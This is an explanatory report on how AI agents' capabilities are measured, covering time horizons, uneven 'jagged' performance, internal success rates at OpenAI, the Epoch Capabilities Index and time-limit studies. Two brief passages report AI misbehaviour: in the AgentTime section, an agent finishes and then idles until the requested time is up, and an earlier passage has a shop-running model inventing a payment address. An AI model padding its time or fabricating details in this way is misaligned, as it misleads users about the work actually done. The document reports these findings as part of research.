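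The estimate is uncertain because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. A curve fitted to the 31 single-token benchmarks gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with a margin of error that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that the model would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a margin of 8 minutes to an hour. One critic objected that the model might well succeed at half of the real tasks that take people two to four hours. When the researchers varied the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of their tasks, the estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

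Time horizons varied even more between individual benchmarks. The model's horizon was about 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle like sudoku, and about 2.6 hours, more than 600 times as long, for spotting sabotage in a record of another AI's actions. These results come from one model under one set of conditions, and every answer was short.

### What a set of horizons can express

A separate horizon for each domain works well where success falls clearly as tasks get longer and the tests include tasks long enough for agents to fail often. Software and desktop work in early 2026 roughly fit this description. If a profile listed an agent at 12 hours for software and 15 minutes for desktop tasks, a manager could see that half an hour of filling in web forms was riskier to assign than half a day of programming. Each entry would also have to state the conditions, such as whether the agent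 could reason in writing and which tools it had. These conditions can shift a horizon as much as a change of domain can, but accounting for them only requires more entries of the same kind.

When success barely varies with task length, a plain success rate is more informative than a time horizon. In the workers' survey, raters accepted 49.8% of the answers to legal tasks, the lowest share of any group of occupations, and task length had no detectable effect on acceptance. METR likewise recommends reporting percentages for video questions.

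The time a task takes a human is also a poor guide to whether an agent can do it when the difficulty lies in missing context. Epoch AI gives the example of email. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, and language models have long been able to write good ones. But a reply about a possible job depends on whether the person answering wants the job, and a reply about a project may depend on a conversation that the model has no access to. Writing time therefore wouldn't separate the emails an agent can answer from those it can't, and a profile would need to record what the agent has access to.

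The demands that XLANG Lab labelled need their own index, because they make some short tasks harder than others of the same length. Judgement may be another such demand, because the models did worse on it in METR's November update.

Researchers can also infer a task's difficulty from how well models do on it, rather than from how long it takes people. *BRIDGE* (2026) builds a difficulty scale this way, then calibrates it against known human times so that researchers can estimate how long new tasks would take people without timing anyone. Closing a drifting pop-up would count as difficult on such a scale if most models failed at it, and converting that difficulty into human minutes would then greatly overestimate how long the task takes people.

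A single difficulty scale also works best if models find the same tasks hard, but the two strongest model families in the OSWorld 2.0 tests found different tasks hard. On tasks that require visual precision, GPT-5.5 earned 51.2% of the available credit and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9%. On tasks where the agent has to recognise when to stop and ask the user, Claude Opus 4.7 led 52.0% to 43.1%. Only six tasks tested this second skill, so the lead could be due to which six XLANG Lab happened to choose.

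## How uneven are agents at real work?

Benchmark designers decide in advance what a task contains and what counts as success. Nobody does this in ordinary work, so an agent's results there are harder to measure, but they are a better guide to whether a user can hand over a job. These results also differ a lot between jobs that look equally hard, a pattern people often call the "jagged frontier" of AI.

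### The experiment with consultants

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces the word "jagged" to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the management professor Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, and others had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

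One assignment was to develop a new shoe for a neglected market, which involved 18 small tasks such as listing ideas and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster and received much higher marks for quality. The other assignment was to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers had designed it so that the spreadsheet was misleading without the notes. Consultants without AI got the right answer about 84% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for those with GPT-4.

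The "frontier" was the boundary between tasks GPT-4 could do well and tasks it couldn't. It was jagged because two assignments that seemed about equally hard fell on different sides of it. The experiment measured how AI affected people's work, not what an agent could do alone, and some consultants may have trusted a persuasive wrong answer. People now use "jagged" to describe the competence of AI itself. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models jagged because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

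### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

Some of the most detailed figures on agents at work come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026. They cover how OpenAI's own research staff, who include scientists and people who build infrastructure or manage projects, use coding agents.

Nobody had timed a person on these tasks or written a program to grade them, so OpenAI had to work out their size and outcome afterwards. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the method. An AI agent classified the tasks researchers had given to coding agents, using an estimate of how long each would take a person. It judged success only where it could find out what had happened, and OpenAI left uncertain cases out of the results. This may make agents look better than they are, because tasks with a clear outcome are probably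 easier for them.

For November, OpenAI updated the method and estimated how often agents succeeded without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring models for problems during training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

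If the coding tasks were longer, that could explain some of this gap. But in the October figures, doubling the human time reduced the odds of success by only about 37%. At that rate, the coding tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks to explain the whole gap, so most of it probably comes from other differences in the work or from which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

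The agents can be useful even with a success rate below 50%, because a researcher who can quickly recognise a failed attempt loses little from it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

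An intervention does not always mean that the agent was failing. In the September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. People may have stepped in to correct a mistake in some cases, and to answer a reasonable question or tell the agent about a change of plan in others. The unaided rate doesn't count any task with an intervention as a success, so although it is a strict test of whether an agent can work unaided, it is a poor measure of how much useful work gets done.

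### What people choose to hand over

The 46% figure covers only the tasks that researchers gave to agents. People tend to delegate what they expect to work, so the rate for all their two-to-four-hour tasks could be much lower. The figure can also change when researchers change what they delegate. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If its users delegate equal numbers of each, its success rate is 50%. Once they learn its weaknesses, they might delegate three routine tasks for every unfamiliar one, and the rate would rise to 65% even though the agent hadn't changed. Now suppose a better model succeeds at 90% of routine tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and its users trust it more and delegate three unfamiliar tasks for every routine one. The rate would fall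 to 52.5%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

OpenAI's researchers may have started giving agents harder or easier tasks. The September report describes a shift towards higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to hide improvement in the agents. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this shift, but researchers could still have chosen easier or harder tasks of the same length. Planning made up very little of what the agents produced, so the overall success rates are almost no guide to how well agents would plan.

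To remove this selection effect, OpenAI could give agents a random sample of all the tasks its researchers face, including those nobody would normally delegate. This would be expensive, and some tasks would be too risky to include.

According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate covers more than delegated tasks. It gives more weight to tasks that take people longer and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It indicates how much of the work has moved to AI but doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds alone.

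### A work week or twelve minutes?

The success rates at OpenAI look low beside METR's results, which put the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues from this gap that horizons based on benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam uses OpenAI's November figures and similar data that Google published in the model card (a document describing a model and its tests) for Gemini 4 Argon.

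Naam compares 80% horizons on benchmarks with those for work at OpenAI and Google. He estimates the benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR horizons. His estimate for the best models on September 1 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for work at OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam matches the benchmark estimates to the models used in the companies' data, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

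A simple calculation from OpenAI's published rates gives a similar result. Fitting METR's formula to the two length bands, with every task placed at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, gives an 80% horizon for OpenAI in October of about 16 minutes. This figure is rough because it extends a curve based on tasks of two to eight hours to much shorter ones.

Internal and benchmark horizons measure different things, however, partly because METR times people who are new to a project. METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), includes a small comparison on METR's own software, in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, a task that OpenAI counts as one hour might count as five hours or more for METR.

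Another difference is that some requests at work can't succeed. The data may not exist, or the idea a researcher wants to test may be unworkable. Naam discusses this objection in a reply to critics. Impossible tasks matter most at high success rates. If 15% of tasks became impossible for the four-hour agent in the earlier worked example, its 80% horizon would fall from 48 minutes to about 10, but its 50% horizon would fall only from 4 hours to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

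A factor of five from the choice of people and another five from impossible requests would together produce a 25-fold gap. Most of the 33-fold gap could therefore appear even if agents were equally good at the same tasks in both settings. Ordinary timing errors would not explain a gap that large, since the systematic error ErnestScribbler considered changes a horizon by a factor of only 2.3.

This doesn't show that agents are as good at office work as on benchmarks. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI itself reported worse results on its employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify, and that people disagree about how to interpret this. Nobody has yet had METR's testers and OpenAI's classifier estimate the length of the same tasks, which would at least show how much of the gap comes from measuring length differently.

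Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark trends predict. Whether they are depends on the success rate chosen. On the simple calculation from OpenAI's two bands, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. But the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. That is still fast, though slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The two horizons grew at different rates because agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Changes in what researchers delegated could also have contributed.

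Naam is right that a manager shouldn't expect to delegate a week of ordinary research to a model just because it has a one-week horizon on METR's tasks. But this doesn't show that the charts are wrong, as his title claims, because a chart can correctly describe performance on one set of tasks and still poorly predict performance on another.

### Tasks without a quick check

METR has begun to test work that a program can't easily score. In their November update on capabilities that "are getting harder to measure", Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment and matter for AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

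METR grades recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, according to Newsroom America, and models of a year ago "clearly below the bar". But the same article reports that METR's staff didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Both could be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using. The grades show a year of clear progress, but they don't mean that METR can now leave the design of its tests to AI.

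One explanation for the weakness is that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and becomes more likely to produce the ones that succeed, suits some tasks better than others. It works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer immediately. But it may take months to learn whether a choice of research direction was right, and experts may still disagree afterwards. This makes it hard to train or test a model on such decisions. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

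Interviews at OpenAI also suggest that agents' abilities are uneven. The Rundown AI reports that staff criticised their agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". In the sample of ideas that OpenAI examined, staff said that people had come up with the ones behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore have weak judgment on average and still contribute good ideas, especially if people select the best ones.

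### Code that passes its tests

Even in programming, an automatic check may cover only part of the job. In August 2025, METR compared automatic and human scoring on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. Human reviewers judged that none of its work could be added to the projects as it stood. The code often did what it was supposed to, but it lacked tests of its own, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

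METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes, on average, to make a successful attempt ready to merge. This was about a third of the time the whole task would have taken, so the agent's work could still be useful. But a test that counts such an attempt as a complete success overstates how well the agent can work unaided.

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed AI-written changes that had passed its tests. After adjusting for maintainers being inconsistent and sometimes rejecting good human work, METR concluded that they would have rejected about half of the changes. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their code after a review. The agents in both comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold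 for current models.

Automatic tests may also exaggerate the differences between kinds of work. If agents pass the tests on 80% of software tasks but only half of that code is fit to merge, their real success rate is 40%, which may be close to their success rate on written reports that people judge as a whole. A profile that compares the two should use the same standard for both.

### What do the weak spots have in common?

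Agents seem to do worse when they lack context, when the goal is unclear, and when feedback is slow or costly. Each of these explanations fits only some of the evidence.

Missing context could explain many of the rejected code changes, since maintainers often have preferences they never wrote down. But agents can still be well suited to work that depends on a lot of private knowledge. OpenAI's staff report that agents are excellent at finding faults in the company's own research infrastructure. Attendance has fallen at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team has stopped holding them. Code, logs and error messages often contain what an agent needs to find these faults. The obstacle may therefore be context that an agent can't look up, more than context that is specific to one company.

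The evidence about tasks with unclear goals comes mainly from METR's judgment tasks and complaints by OpenAI's researchers. It is thin because people rarely delegate such tasks. Poor answers are also hard to distinguish from ones the judge merely dislikes, although METR reduces this problem by asking people who would use the evaluations.

Differences in feedback may explain the gap between monitoring training runs and working on serving code. An agent watching a training run gets a stream of measurements and can often see when one goes wrong, but faults in serving code may appear only when thousands of people use the system at once. This is a guess, since the two jobs also differ in the skills they require and in how much has to be right before the work counts as done.

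Slow feedback also leaves people with more to check. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update old scientific programs. The agents could make the programs faster, but much of the human work shifted from writing code to checking that the results were still correct, since a program can run without errors and still produce incorrect results.

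In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI. The withdrawn manuscripts were a small part of a very large advance in mathematics, but they show how an undetected mistake can spread when an agent builds on its earlier results.

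Some failures don't fit any of these explanations. Toner describes an early experiment in which an Anthropic model ran a small shop for the company's employees. The model made up an address for receiving payments, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. The goal was fairly clear, and the model only needed to check a price.

All of this evidence compares jobs that usually differ in several ways at once. Designing an evaluation, for example, involves an unclear goal, slow feedback and a lot of unwritten knowledge about what METR needs. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give agents several versions of the same job. They could ask an agent to write serving code with and without a realistic simulation of heavy traffic, or with and without the maintainers' notes on earlier failures. If success rose sharply with the simulation but hardly changed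 with the notes, poor feedback would explain the agent's difficulty with that job better than missing knowledge would.

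## Does one general ability lie behind the scores?

There is a strong case for using a single score to compare agents, even though their results can be uneven across jobs, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a benchmark from another category predicts the order of models almost as well as one from the same category.

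In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman described the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a general intelligence contributed to performance on all the tests. If AI models have something similar, one score can save a lot of work. A company choosing between ten new models could run a few tests on each and predict roughly how they would rank on its own tasks, including tasks that have no benchmark.

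But some of the correlation comes from progress over time. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks look more alike when their data cover a long period, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. A buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, and their ranking may change more from test to test than the correlations suggest.

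### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have results on only some of these, and new models do so well on the oldest benchmarks that their scores there no longer distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the index's method, which addresses both problems by using models with scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose model A scored 90% on an old benchmark and model B scored 40% on a new one. These scores can't be compared directly. But if a third model scored 60% on the old benchmark and 45% on the new one, A did better than the third model and B did worse, so A is probably more capable than B.

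The ECI does this for all models and benchmarks at once, using item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model m should get on a benchmark b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes:

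| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the benchmark scores alone, ignoring who made a model, when it came out and how much computing power went into it. This produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and the published ECI is the average of that range. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its capability.

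The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But that equality comes from the formula, and users may care about things that don't increase in proportion to the score.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had a record ECI of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a few days later. Epoch AI calculated that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. At the faster rate, five points is about four months of progress.

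Small differences in ECI mean less. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within two points of it, so the index could not reliably rank the four. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results and refits the formula. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* used an earlier edition in which GPT-6 Astra had 166 points, while in November it had 169.

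### What is left after general ability?

The ECI formula assumes that each model has one capability. Factor studies test this by looking for the smallest number of hidden quantities that can account for a table of scores. They report the share of the variance (the differences between models' scores) each quantity explains.

Early studies found different numbers of factors behind the scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, together explained most of the variance. In the same year Ilić found a single general factor in other data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. One component explained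 nearly 80% of the variance on standard benchmarks, and three explained about 97%. These samples included both very small and very large models, which probably increased the share of variance explained by the first component, since a large model usually outscores a tiny one on every task.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the analysis on the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance. The benchmarks that mattered most to it all had positive weights of similar size, so it was close to their simple average. The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data, and the rest were indistinguishable from noise.

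The second component separated models that were good at computer use and office tasks from models that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, which is why Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Because the component has general capability removed, a model's score on it shows which kind of work the model does better than its general level would predict, not how good the model is overall.

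These results support using a single number as a good first approximation, with two caveats. Epoch AI estimated each of the many missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the data look simpler than they are. The method also finds only patterns that several benchmarks share, so if only one benchmark tests a skill, such as recognising when to stop and ask the user, differences in that skill look the same as noise.

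Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could each produce a strong first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all these abilities and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, so a strong first component doesn't show which explanation is right.

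The difference matters to someone who wants an agent to do a job unlike any that its developer trained it on. In the deep world, a high ECI is good evidence that the agent can do that job, but in the contingent world it is good evidence only for jobs that developers have worked on. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent world, though such training could improve other skills too. Someone could test this by checking whether a benchmark for an unusual skill correlates with the others, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual.

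### Uneven but parallel profiles

Even a perfect general factor would leave agents far better at some tasks than at others. In the simplest form of item response theory, called the Rasch model, the log-odds of success are

ability − difficulty.

The table shows what this implies for three invented agents with abilities of 2, 1 and 0.

| Task (difficulty) | Agent A (ability 2) | Agent B (ability 1) | Agent C (ability 0) |
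|---|---|---|---|
| Refund claim (−2) | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| Expense report (0) | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Volunteers' rota (3) | 27% | 12% | 5% |

Agent A almost always gets the refund right and usually gets the rota wrong, so its competence is very uneven. Yet it beats B on every task, and B always beats C. On the log-odds scale, their profiles are parallel lines one unit apart. A full table for 100 agents and 1,000 tasks would have 100,000 entries, but this formula could reproduce it from 1,100 numbers, one for each agent and one for each task.

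Jaggedness and a general ability can exist together because people judge jaggedness by how hard tasks look to them, whereas the difficulties in the ECI reflect how hard benchmarks are for AI models. A task that is trivial for people can be hard for every model. Correlations between benchmarks would not show this, because they depend only on how models compare with one another. If every model's log-odds of success on one benchmark fell by the same amount, their order on it would not change.

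A high rank therefore isn't enough to decide whether to delegate work to an agent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. The best model available can still be too weak for a hard task, so a manager needs to know the difficulty of the task as well as the agent's score.

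If profiles are parallel, however, a manager needs only one score per agent and a shared table of task difficulties, instead of a separate profile for each agent. The agents also rank in the same order however the average is weighted. In the table above, A comes first whether a user cares mainly about refunds or mainly about rotas.

The same applies to whole domains if each has a fixed offset, meaning that its tasks are harder for all agents by the same amount. Computer use and software engineering roughly fit this pattern, because horizons in both grew at a similar rate and the gap between them stayed large. METR found a gap of 40 to 100 times in 2025, which lowers the log-odds of success by 3.2 to 4.0 at METR's usual steepness. An agent that succeeds at 90% of software tasks of a certain length would then succeed at only 14% to 27% of desktop tasks of the same length. One entry in the shared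 table can record this difference as long as it is the same for every agent.

A fixed offset stops working when one domain improves faster than another. At the rates METR found for Tesla's driving software and for language models on METR's software tasks, the ratio between the two horizons grows more than fivefold in a year. But these rates come from different systems, each measured in only one domain. The comparison suggests that an agent's software score shouldn't be used to predict how well another system drives. It can't show whether the profiles of general-purpose agents cross.

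Even if general-purpose agents improve faster at some tasks than at others, they may not need separate profiles. The ECI formula gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, so the same gain in capability raises the log-odds of success on ARC-AGI more than twice as much as on WeirdML. If all models follow the same path, each model still needs only one score, though the shared table must also list a slope for each benchmark or domain. A single score fails when two models with the same score have different strengths, or when a model with a lower score does better at some kinds of work.

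### Where profiles cross

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, each index keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from its results in that domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

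Lee compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 in this way:

| Model | General ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it was behind the other model on software. A single score therefore could not rank the two models correctly for both kinds of work.

The crossing is fairly small. On a benchmark with a difficulty halfway between the two models' software scores and a slope like ARC-AGI's, the three-point gap in software would give Claude Fable 5.1 about 58% and GPT-6 Astra 42%. With a slope like WeirdML's, the scores would be 53% and 47%. Three points equal about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate and are within the usual margin of error for a single model. But the pattern has lasted too long to be noise. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms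 at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general scores predicted. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

Epoch AI scales the mathematics and software indices to rise at the same pace as the general one. Readers can therefore use them to see that two models have different strengths, but not to tell whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

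Other tests found similar reversals. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall result but did badly at software engineering. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis in long office projects than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but presented them less well. GPT-5.6 Sol still had the best presentation of any model tested. A newer model with a higher general score can therefore be a worse choice for someone who needs attractive slides.

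Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index, which placed GPT-6 Astra five points below Claude Fable 5.1, while the ECI placed it above. If the two models' profiles were parallel and the measurements were exact, any two averages with positive weights would rank the models in the same order. The disagreement must therefore come from crossing profiles, measurement error or both.

### Following a time limit

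Benchmarks usually test whether a model can do a task, so a general factor drawn from them may miss other things users need from an agent, such as the ability to work for as long as it is told. For example, a user might ask an agent to spend an hour improving a report, and want it neither to stop after ten minutes nor to use three hours of paid computing time.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. They added an instruction to each task telling the agent to keep working for a full period, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, in fresh sessions with different time requests. A timer outside the agent's workspace recorded how long each attempt took.

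| Agent | Typical factor by which it missed the requested time | Runs within 5% of the requested time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 2.9 | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 1.8 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 1.2 | 63% |

An agent asked to work for an hour misses the requested time by a factor of three if it stops after 20 minutes or after three hours. Claude Fable 5.1 usually ran over the shortest time requested for a task and stopped before the longest. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long, compared with 5.0 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.1 times for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, except on open-ended tasks where there was always something left to improve.

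The harness explains little of the difference, so the result is useful evidence about the models themselves. On a smaller set of tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 in Codex and GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code. Fable 5.1 still missed by a typical factor of 3.0, and GPT-6 Astra by 1.3.

This reversal is also much larger than the one in software. Lee put Fable 5.1 two points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the general ECI, so a single score would predict that Fable 5.1 was slightly better at following a time limit. But its odds of finishing within 5% of the requested time were about one-fifteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a gap that large would correspond to about 13 ECI points, or almost a year of progress, in GPT-5.6 Sol's favor.

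Developers might be able to close this gap quickly, since keeping to a time limit is a narrow skill and an agent can check a clock. An agent can also keep to the limit without working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and found 14 in which it had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. Someone who only needs a correct answer may prefer an agent that stops when it is done, but a user with a fixed budget would need each agent's profile to list this skill separately.

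### Time horizons as ability scores

METR's time horizon also gives each agent one number, but in units of human time. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and estimated both a horizon and an ability score for each AI. These scores, called *Rasch abilities*, have no natural unit. When Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted them to fit on METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). The scores were visibly closer to METR's figures than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were.

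The reason is how each method converts ability into time. METR assumes that difficulty follows a straight line, so the logarithm of its horizon is just a rescaled ability. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons also allow for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. This changes the conversion into minutes but has little effect on an AI's estimated ability, which depends on its results on tasks of every length. The near-perfect match would have been worse if difficulty had departed further from a straight line.

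Readers can therefore treat METR's chart as a chart of general ability at METR's tasks, with hours as the labels on the axis. They can trust the order of the agents and the steady rise over the years more than any label. If better measurements showed that tasks of a certain length were much easier than expected, the label "four hours" might have to change, but an agent's place on the ability scale could stay almost the same. However, a manager who wants to know whether an agent can do a four-hour job needs the label to be right.

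A plain ability score avoids this problem, but a manager can't tell from it, or from the ECI, what an agent can do. Nguyen and Fithian note that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't use an external unit such as human time, but that this also makes it harder to interpret. The ECI and METR's horizon have given matching estimates of the pace of progress. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, that means a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's earlier estimate for the period since 2023.

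Neither measure shows whether agents with the same score would succeed at the same tasks. For most of their analysis, Nguyen and Fithian assume that one ability for each AI and one difficulty for each task describe the results well enough. But they had to add a correction because an AI's repeated attempts at a task were more alike than these two numbers would predict. Some AIs are evidently better or worse at particular tasks than their general ability suggests.

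## How is a profile built, and how much testing does it need?

Agents with the same general score can be good at different tasks, and a profile can show those differences. Whoever builds a profile has to choose its axes, and researchers have used properties of agency, mental abilities, task demands, and occupations. Some researchers get the values by testing how often an agent succeeds without help, while others classify the system from a description of it.

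### Four properties of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system from 0 to 5 on four properties. One is autonomy, for which they use the scale they adapted from driving automation. The other three are *efficacy* (how much the system can change its environment), *goal complexity* (how complicated a goal it can pursue) and *generality* (the range of tasks it can handle).

An assessor rates efficacy by how large the system's effects are and whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on the physical world. An AI that can make only minor changes rates E.1 in a simulation but E.3 in the physical world. Goal complexity rises from a single goal with a direct path (GC.1) to many subgoals the system must balance and put in order (GC.4). Generality rises from one speciality, such as a single game (G.1), to every cognitive task people do (G.5).

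| Property | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

These profiles leave some systems without an overall order, since Waymo's cars have more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality.

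Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign these levels by reasoning about what each system does, without testing it. They put Claude at E.3, for example, because it works mostly through people but can also operate a computer. A regulator could do the same before a product goes on sale and use the result to choose safeguards.

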